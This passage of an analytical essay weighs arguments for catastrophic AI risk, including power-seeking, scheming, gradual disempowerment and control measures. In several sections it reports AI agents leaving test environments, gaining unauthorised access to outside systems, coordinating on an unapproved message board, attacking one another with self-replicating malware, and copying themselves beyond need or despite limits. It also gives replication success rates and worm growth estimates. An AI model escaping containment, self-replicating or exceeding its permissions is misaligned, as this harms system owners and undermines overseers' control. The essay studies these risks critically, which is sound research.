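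The step from seeking power to getting it has the least support. Carlsmith lists ways a system might try, such as hacking, buying or stealing computing power, paying or deceiving people, and developing weapons. He stresses that none is certain to work, and says real cases would probably involve mechanisms "we are in a very poor position to anticipate". His 40% for this step is therefore partly an estimate of unknown unknowns. Lowering it to 10% would reduce his total from about 5% to 1.3%, and raising it to 90% would increase the total to about 12%.

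### Misuse

With misuse, a person supplies the bad intention, so the argument needs no theory about what goals an AI system might develop.

For cyberattacks, people have already observed the first steps of the mechanism. Engadget reports that OpenAI's agents also broke into Australia's public health insurance system, a German coding forum and a service that distributes Ruby software. If agents can do this when nobody has asked them to, a criminal who controlled similar agents could presumably direct them at worse targets. But to kill millions of people, an attacker would have to do much more than break into a database. They would have to cut off something like water or electricity across a huge area, and keep it off while engineers tried to restore it. Predicting such a disaster would be an extrapolation for one region and a conjecture for the whole world.

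In the case of biological attacks, we know that diseases can kill on a large scale and how they spread. We know less about how much AI helps someone who lacks the skills to make a biological weapon. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Acting on a risk because it can't be ruled out resembles a fat-tail argument, but the companies also had a positive reason to test for this risk, because their models had become good at biology.

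This route has a more clearly specified mechanism than the other two. The claim that it would cause extinction is speculative, because even a very infectious disease usually leaves survivors, and few attackers want to kill everyone.

### Handing over control bit by bit

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes decisive catastrophes, which happen in one sudden event, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption weaken society until it collapses from a shock it would once have survived.

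Kulveit and colleagues describe a related process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, customers and taxpayers. If AI does the work better, institutions need people less, and people lose influence over them. Competition makes this process hard to stop, because a company that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that doesn't.

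People have observed competitive pressure to automate and institutions neglecting groups they don't depend on. The claim that AI would replace most human labour is an extrapolation. The claim that everyone would permanently lose influence is a conjecture, because no society has ever been able to run without its people.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these accounts contain only feedback that makes things worse. People who are losing their jobs and influence would organise, vote and strike. If AI makes 1% of a country's important decisions and its share grows by 30% a year, it passes half in about 15 years. If resistance lowers that growth rate by one percentage point for each percentage point of AI's share, the share levels off at 30%. The two cases look almost the same in the first year or two, so we can't tell from early data which one we are in.

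Jedlička's view has some historical support, but not much. Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of a country permanently banning automation in some field because of labour unrest. The Luddites failed to keep machines out of the English textile industry. New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol because of an old law inspired by worries about automation, but that is a small exception. Unrest also doesn't spread easily between countries, so a country that slows down may fall behind the others. Resistance is therefore a reason to doubt that the process is inevitable, but not to expect it to stop.

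### Would a smarter system find a way?

All these chains are missing a step near the end, and some writers fill the gap by appealing to the system's intelligence. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue that people would lose a conflict with a much smarter AI even though nobody can foresee exactly how. A common comparison is with chess, where a beginner can't predict a program's moves but can predict that it will win.

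When one chess player is rated far above another, we can confidently predict the result without knowing any of the moves in advance. A player rated *D* points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1+10^(−*D*/400)) of the available game points, so a rating lead of 800 gives an expected share of 99%.

But that confidence comes from the records of a huge number of games, not from ignorance. It also depends on chess being a game where both sides start with equal forces and skill decides almost everything. If the program has only a king against a king and queen, any competent player will beat it. In noughts and crosses, a perfect player can only draw with a careful child. Carlsmith makes a similar point about animals: chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled the fate of mice. He adds that outperforming the best individuals doesn't mean outperforming whole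 organisations that have the best available technology, including other AI systems.

The claim that a system would find a way can still be reasonable when there is a relevant record. Attackers have found flaws to exploit in popular software every year so far, so it would be foolish to expect none next year, even though nobody can name them yet. The Hugging Face agents add to this record, since they found a way out of a test that was supposed to contain them. A warning that capable agents will escape from software sandboxes therefore deserves attention, because only the details of the mechanism are unknown.

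There is no such record for defeating humanity. To do that, an AI system would need to act in the physical world, where factories take years to build and experiments take time. People also start with control of nearly all the resources, such as power stations and chip factories. They may hand over much of that control, and the analogy becomes stronger as they do, because an AI system that already ran the factories would be much closer to the chess program's position.

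The argument that "it would find a way" may prove too much. It doesn't apply to the new pasta, which isn't trying to do anything, but it would apply to every opponent that is far more capable than its target. Large governments have more expertise and resources than any band of insurgents, yet governments lose to insurgents fairly often.

### Counting possible goals

Another argument that bad goals are likely doesn't explain how training would produce them. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses schemers, which are systems that behave well in training so that they can gain power later. A system with almost any long-term goal might have a reason to do this, whereas only a few goals are ones its developers want. On this argument, most of the goals that fit good behaviour in training seem to belong to schemers, so training will probably produce one.

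Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would show that neural networks always overfit, meaning they memorise their training examples and fail on new ones. Suppose a network has learned to answer 20 yes-or-no questions and then gets 20 new ones. There are about a million ways to answer the new questions, and only one gets them all right. If every way were equally likely, the network would get about half right, as if by tossing a coin, but real networks often do far better.

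The counting argument is one of the clearest cases of an argument proving too much. Its premise is also true of overfitting, but the conclusion is false there. The mistake is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely, as in Alexander's 50% rule.

Defenders answer that we should weight the possibilities by how likely training is to find them. Training seems to favour simple solutions, and memorising a long list of answers is not simple. A weighted count therefore doesn't predict overfitting, but it might still predict scheming. Suppose there are 1,000 scheming goals and one honest goal, and each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves the chance that training finds it.

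| Extra bits each scheming goal needs | Chance that training produces a schemer |
|---|---|
| 5 | 97% |
| 10 | 49% |
| 15 | 3% |

The reply saves the argument from absurdity but takes away most of its force, because whether to expect scheming now depends on how simple the different goals are for a neural network, and nobody knows how to measure that. Belrose and Pope have shown only that the count gives no reason to expect scheming, not that scheming is unlikely.

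Experiments are a better guide than either count. The Hugging Face agents pursued a high score rather than a random goal, which is roughly what one would expect from systems trained on scores. That supports the worry about optimising a faulty measure more than the worry about schemers. However, a patient schemer would be harder to catch, so the failures researchers notice are not a fair sample.

### Survival by elimination

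Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question round. They start from the argument that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. Then they ask how humanity could survive, and discuss four stories:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
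- Extremely powerful AI has goals that prevent it from destroying humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of doing so.

The chance of destruction is the chance that all four fail, with each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 10% chance of success, humanity has a 66% chance of destruction. At 50% each the figure is about 6%, and at 90% each it is 1 in 10,000. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think that fairly conservative estimates give at least 5%. (They also write that the 90% optimist considers survival 6,561 times as likely as the 10% pessimist does. That is the ratio for destruction. For survival it is only about three.)

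Optimists can use this to see where they need to be confident. Someone who gives the first two stories a combined chance of 80% must give the last two more than 75% to keep the total risk below 5%. The stories cover a few thousand years, so the results aren't comparable with forecasts for this century.

But the framework doesn't supply a mechanism. A footnote sets aside the question of how AI would destroy humanity, and AI counts as "extremely powerful" if it has the capabilities needed to threaten human survival. A critic who doubts that any AI could threaten human survival therefore has to defend the first story, that science will hit a barrier, even if the critic's doubt is about whether intelligence alone could ever be enough.

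The same method can be applied to a new pasta shape. The shape may never become popular, governments may ban it, it may be harmless, or shops may recall it in time. If each of these stories has a 50% chance of being true, the shape has a 6% chance of destroying humanity. This is absurd because we have excellent evidence that pasta is harmless, so the chance of the third story should be practically 100%. Moving the burden of proof to the optimists therefore doesn't settle the question by itself, and the result for AI depends on the specific reasons for doubting each story.

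Cappelen and colleagues expect AI systems and people to come into conflict over resources, and expect people's attempts to control AI to create further conflict. One of their critics, Rory Svarc, objects that conflict needn't end in destruction, since countries often have conflicting goals without wiping each other out. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries deter each other, and that deterrence works only between opponents of roughly comparable power. That is a fair answer, but it assumes that the AI has already become vastly more powerful than people. They also concede that some traditional arguments for expecting AI to seek power may fail if we know nothing about its goals.

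Another critic, Leonard Dung, points out that the four stories may not be the only ones. For example, several superhuman systems might keep each other in check. The method therefore gives only an upper limit on the risk. Cappelen and colleagues accept this but doubt that the limit is much too high. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. If the friend didn't come, they argue, it would be odd for the real reason not to be on the list.

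The party comparison supports Dung's position more than theirs. We can trust the list for parties because we have been to many of them. Nobody has seen a civilisation live alongside extremely powerful AI, so a list of the ways to survive it could easily be incomplete. If we allow for unknown ways of dying, we should allow for unknown ways of surviving too.

Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, thinks the model also leaves out some ways a catastrophe could happen. It suits decisive catastrophes, but in an accumulative one, weaker systems could still undermine institutions even if a scientific barrier prevented more powerful AI. Her example is the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had gradually reduced their cash reserves, and for years nothing went wrong because a bank that ran short could borrow from another. When a shock came, the whole system was fragile. This kind of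 danger produces no early accident that might persuade people to ban the technology, so regulators would have to test the system's resilience directly, as central banks now do with stress tests.

Cappelen and colleagues answer that their model already covers this. If weak AI led to human extinction over hundreds of years, then it was powerful enough to destroy humanity, so AI never reached the barrier in their sense. This keeps the model consistent, but "extremely powerful" then means little more than "powerful enough to have caused extinction". Vredenburgh's stress tests are more useful because we could use them to check in advance whether the danger was building up.

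### Missing steps and normal technology

Many accounts of AI catastrophe assume that AI could improve AI, with each improvement speeding up the next until the system is far beyond human control. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this assumption needs much more support than its defenders have given, because good ideas tend to become harder to find and progress runs into bottlenecks.

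Suppose each improvement makes research 10% faster but makes the next improvement 5% harder. Each step then takes about 4.5% less time than the last. If the first takes a month, any number of steps would fit into 22 months, unless the process reached a limit. If each step is instead 20% harder than the last, each takes longer and progress slows. So we can't tell which will happen just from knowing that AI speeds up AI research.

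Carlsmith replies that his argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Many systems that improve gradually could still take over if they all had the wrong goals and ran most of the economy. Cappelen and colleagues likewise think that AI of roughly human ability could be an existential threat. These replies are reasonable, but slower progress gives people more time to notice and correct failures, and it weakens the comparison with an unbeatable chess player.

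In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor make the broader case that AI is like electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades and under human control. They separate the invention of new methods from the slower work of building products and getting people and organisations to use them. Companies and regulators are especially slow to trust new systems where mistakes could kill. They also distinguish capability from power. People decide what even a very capable system can access, and they can limit its power with familiar methods that don't require solving alignment, such as audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs.

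This is the most useful criticism of the loss-of-control argument because it targets the argument's weakest step, from seeking power to getting it. It also requires people who predict disaster to explain why so many separate barriers would fail. One response, *AI is Not Normal Technology* by oliviahelens, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't a reason to think the essay is false.

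A better reply is that in 2026 OpenAI's agents left a test environment and gained access that nobody had granted. Slow adoption was no protection, and the familiar controls failed. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one we get.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this is how normal technologies become safer. Boilers exploded and aircraft crashed, and engineers investigated and fixed the faults. OpenAI brought in outsiders to investigate and later cancelled a release, much as a manufacturer might. But investigators need to know that an accident has happened and have full access to the evidence. A reader of the METR and Redwood report on LessWrong complained that OpenAI had given the investigators very restricted access. According to Rai, in late September the company was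 still reviewing what its models had done and said it might find more incidents.

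## Does AI pass the tests of fat tails and self-propagation?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own computers, so OpenAI could find them and switch them off. A system that had copied itself onto other people's machines would be much harder to stop. Researchers have taken far more care in measuring this ability to spread than in measuring the severity of AI accidents.

### What a system needs in order to copy itself

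*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as setting up a complete working replica on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the model's weights, the program built around the model, and the software needed to run them. To make copies and keep them running, a system would need:

- access to its weights
- computing power, which it would have to buy or steal
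- money for whatever it can't steal
- a way to survive when people try to remove it

Self-copying is harder for the strongest systems because they are so large. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters and have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor them. At one byte per parameter, sending a model of that size over a gigabit-per-second connection would take about 11 hours, while sending one with 27 billion parameters would take less than four minutes. Anyone can also download the weights of many small models, but companies guard the weights of their best ones. So for now, the easiest models to copy are among the less capable.

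The British government's AI Security Institute measures the separate skills with tests called RepliBench. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at simplified versions of the early steps, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. The institute thought real-world success unlikely because a system would have to complete several steps in a row undetected.

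An average of 60% overstates how close these systems were. A system that succeeds 90% of the time at each of two early steps and 30% of the time at each of two later ones also averages 60%, but it completes all four only 7% of the time.

### From separate skills to a whole chain

By spring 2026, researchers at the nonprofit Palisade Research were testing the whole sequence. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), they told AI agents to break into a server and install a working AI model on it. The success rates below exclude runs in which the agent refused.

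| Model in control | Refusals | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 of 40 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 of 50 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 46 of 82 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | 11 of 59 | 33% |

The improvement within nine months is striking, but Claude and GPT installed an open model rather than copying themselves, because they had no access to their own weights. GPT-5.4's success rate also falls to 15% if we count refusals as failures. Refusals offer less protection with open models because, as the AI Security Institute notes, people can cheaply remove a model's trained tendency to refuse.

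In one demonstration, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a server in Canada. The model copied its own weights to a server in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next one spread to India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it.

*R*, the average number of new copies that each copy makes, depends on both the success rate per attempt and the number of attempts. In another set of tests, a larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of attempts at the first link of a chain, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. At 6%, the number of copies would tend to shrink unless each copy made at least 17 attempts on equally weak targets before someone removed it. But software can make many attempts. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an AI-driven worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer) that researchers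 released into an isolated network. Its individual attacks were unreliable, but its copies could keep returning to difficult machines until an attack worked.

Each Palisade target had one easily exploited flaw and no further defences. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compares many such test environments to "soft jelly". He says that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would be very noticeable, and that he knows of nobody who has done this outside a laboratory.

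### Could small models live on household devices?

Zhou and Freeman (2026), two Anthropic researchers, argue in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves across cheap devices such as television boxes. They ran a 26-billion-parameter model split across 15 boxes costing about $55 each. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), it produced 0.39 tokens, or short pieces of text, per second. At that speed, a 300-word page would take about 17 minutes.

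In a separate experiment, they placed a worm on a simulated network of eight machines. GLM-5.2, a large open model, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to 华尔街见闻. However, it was installing a model with 8 billion parameters rather than itself. Small models could do many of the steps but couldn't reliably complete the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026 if those models keep improving at their past rate.

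Nolan quotes the software executive Gregory Kurtzer, who says the experiment "was engineered to succeed". The researchers' software launched the programs, the researchers instructed the programs to spread, and the target machines required no password. The researchers could reasonably leave out the break-in and study only the installation step, because others had already studied break-ins. But different models succeeded at the two steps, against different targets, so the results don't show that any one small model can do both.

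Even a successful worm of this kind would have little computing power. Kimwolf, an ordinary botnet (a network of hijacked devices), infected more than two million machines. According to *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), an AI botnet of that size would have the computing power of only about 40 specialised AI chips. A large data centre has many thousands. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) says that future systems might break into data centres, but that Anthropic's experiments did not demonstrate this.

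Growth would also take weeks. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double every few days. Growing from one group of 15 devices to two million takes 17 doublings, or about seven weeks at three days each. Internet providers can isolate infected networks, and *Anthropic предупреждает* says that 92% of an earlier botnet, Mirai, was gone after 14 days of this. At that rate of removal, an outbreak would shrink if it took more than about four days to double, and grow if it took less. This assumes, optimistically, that providers everywhere act at once and that the worm doesn't adapt. Because *R* is close to 1, a small error in either rate could change the forecast from the worm dying out to it spreading widely.

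### Do systems copy themselves without being told to?

All these experiments measured whether a system can spread, not whether it would try to. The AI Security Institute reported no evidence up to late 2025 that models had tried to replicate spontaneously.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, gave 21 models jobs in which copying themselves was useful but not requested. In one job, an online service slowed down when too many people used it, and the agent running it could start more copies of itself to share the work. More than half of the models showed a marked tendency to start more copies than they needed. Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct did so in all ten trials of that job, while Claude Sonnet 4 restored the service in all ten without starting too many copies.

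When the instructions also forbade using the cluster's resources, o4-mini copied itself in 20% of trials instead of 90%, while one version of Qwen3-32b still did so in 90%. So some models ignore limits on copying. But the agents were misusing permission they already had to manage the computers. That is far short of escaping, because the extra copies stayed on those computers, where the owner could reach them.

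### What spread in the incidents of 2026?

METR's investigators found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They coordinated through the unapproved message board, so a plan spread among agents that were already running. Coordination can make an attack much stronger, but a company can still stop all the agents as long as they all depend on its computers.

Code spread in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed the same month. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's models gained access to three organisations' systems, and Anadolu Agency reported that a software package made by one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 outside systems. The package was not a copy of Mythos 5, so those systems could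 run it without being able to run the model.

Code written by a model can also copy itself. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three agents running the same Claude model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The agents attacked one another with self-replicating malware. Like any computer worm, that malware could in principle outlast the agents that wrote it, but it would not carry their ability to plan.

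The loss-of-control argument depends on a model installing itself on outsiders' machines, and none of these accounts describes that. The incidents do make the first step, unauthorised access, much less hypothetical.

### What can incident records show about severity?

The AI Incident Database has collected reports of harm and near-harm since 2020, and the OECD runs a similar monitor based on news stories. These records are useful for learning what goes wrong, but much less useful for estimating a tail, because they have no common unit of harm. One entry may describe a single faked photograph and another a fault that affected thousands of people.

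News coverage can also make the tail look fatter than it is. Suppose AI harms follow a power law with an exponent of 1.5, and journalists are twice as likely to report a harm that is ten times larger. As long as reporting is incomplete, the recorded harms will appear to have an exponent of about 1.2.

The lack of a disaster so far is also only limited evidence against a fat tail. In a complete record of 1,000 harms with an exponent of 0.5, we would expect about 32 to be more than 1,000 times the minimum size. If there were none, we could rule that exponent out. But the chance of seeing none would be 37% with an exponent of 1, and 97% with 1.5. Older incidents also involved weaker systems with less access, so even a perfect record of them may be a poor guide to the next ones.

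Anthropic's disclosure is better than most because it includes the number of attempts as well as the failures. Axios reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. Three breaches in that many runs is about one in 47,000. But this rate doesn't measure how bad a breach could be, and it would be wrong to treat the runs as 141,000 independent trials if one misconfigured environment exposed many of them.

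The best evidence of a fat tail comes from ordinary cyber losses. Maillart and Sornette's data on breaches and Henderson and colleagues' data on insurance claims both suggested tail exponents of about 0.7. Attacks by AI agents pass through the same networks and exploit the same shared software, so there is no obvious reason for their tail to be thinner. But this evidence covers lost records and affected companies, not deaths.

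### Many copies of one model

Large losses become more likely when many systems fail for the same reason. Suppose 1,000 firms each rely on an AI agent, and each underlying model has a 1% chance per year of a fault that disables every firm using it. These faults disable ten firms a year on average, however many different models there are, but the chance of a very bad year depends heavily on the number of models.

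| | 1,000 different models | Ten models, 100 firms each | One model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 100 firms fail | practically zero | 9.6% | 1% |
| All 1,000 fail | practically zero | 1 in 10^20 | 1% |

Having ten AI suppliers instead of one makes moderate disasters more common and total failure almost impossible, provided their models fail independently. But if there were a 1-in-1,000 chance that all ten models shared a flaw, the chance of total failure would be about 1 in 1,000.

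The tests by Zhang and colleagues give evidence for both sides of this example. Copies of the same model behaved alike. Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct overdid the copying in all ten trials, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in none. The large differences between models suggest that a mixed population would be less likely to fail all at once, but ten trials of 2024 and 2025 models can't show how far this generalises.

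Copies of one model can behave similarly without sharing a purpose. The three Claude agents in Anthropic's experiment had the same weights and still attacked one another, because they had different instructions. This should somewhat reassure anyone who pictures a million copies of one model as a single army. But all three agents damaged what they were working on, and damage to a computer system may matter just as much to its owner when the agents aren't cooperating.

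Shared weaknesses are also plausible. The AI Security Institute has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested, though these may differ between systems, and the effort required differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. A developer that rents one model to many customers can correct a fault for all of them at once, but nobody can do that for an open model that people have already downloaded.

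Human checks limit losses when they happen before an agent acts, and in finance such checks seem to be getting rarer. The AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI systems to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let systems take actions such as transferring assets, rather than only read and analyse data. The study counted available tools and did not measure how much money people let agents move, so it is evidence that barriers are falling but not that use is widespread. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would give organisations longer to learn from small failures before a large one is possible.

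### AI beside the other cases

The table applies the three tests to catastrophic harm from each technology. The last column covers whether anything independent of the technology's own safety record limits the worst case. Answering that question settled most of the collider dispute.

| Technology | Mechanism | Fat tail | Self-propagation | Independent bound on the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
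| Particle colliders | Described, but key steps lack support | Hardly applies, as the feared loss is all or nothing | Yes, if the feared objects exist | Mostly, from cosmic rays and stars |
| Persistent chemicals | Build-up is well understood, harm often isn't | Not measured | No, but they travel and last | No |
| Genetically modified crops | Supported for escaping genes, not for ruin | No evidence | Limited | Partial, as no plant grows everywhere |
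| Nuclear power | Well understood | Possible up to a regional limit | No | Yes, from the physics of reactors |
| Mirror bacteria | Supported in part by tests on molecules | Expected from unchecked growth, no data | Probably, if they can live in the wild | None known |
| AI | Early steps observed, last steps conjectured | Likely for cyber losses, unknown for deaths | Partly shown in easy tests | None known |

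Nobody has measured a fat tail of catastrophic harm for any of the six, so the fat-tail test distinguishes them least, even though it should be central to a fat-tail argument. Self-propagation and the lack of a bound distinguish them better, and AI most resembles mirror bacteria on both.

A sceptic would split the AI row in two and accept a mechanism for very costly cyberattacks but not for extinction. A worried researcher would keep a single row and rely on the analogy with an unbeatable chess player, though no comparable record supports that analogy.

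The sceptic and the worried researcher would disagree about the tail mainly because they interpret past incidents differently. The sceptic thinks years of mostly small harms suggest that people step in before harms become severe, while the worried researcher sees those harms as the product of systems that had little access and are already out of date. Both interpretations fit the records, so "unknown" is the right entry for deaths.

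The entry for self-propagation could change soonest. A sceptic would write "no", since the researchers told the models to spread and gave them weak targets. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that experts worry more about criminals using AI agents to automate known techniques than about AI acting out of control on its own. This suggests that people would be involved at the start, but a worm released by a criminal could keep spreading after his arrest. A worried researcher would point to the rise from 6% to 81% and write "soon". The most informative result would be a small model completing every step against normally protected machines, which nobody has reported.

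Two leading developers have meanwhile given autonomous replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic at first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards but had dropped it by 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. The companies may have had good reasons, since being able to copy itself doesn't make a system dangerous in other ways. But they made these changes while AI systems' measured ability to replicate was rising quickly.

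On the last column, the sceptic would say that chips, electricity and factories limit what any AI system can do. They do limit how fast it could grow, as the 40-chip estimate illustrates, but they don't show that the worst outcome falls short of catastrophe. The survival of the stars does show this for most collider fears, but AI has no equivalent of the cosmic-ray record because nothing like the release of many copies of a capable artificial agent has ever happened in nature.

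Finding a bound is easier for one particular system than for AI in general. A program that reads X-rays on a computer with no network connection can misdiagnose the patients of one hospital, but it can't do much else. That bound holds only if the computer really is disconnected, and Anthropic's testers wrongly assumed that theirs was.
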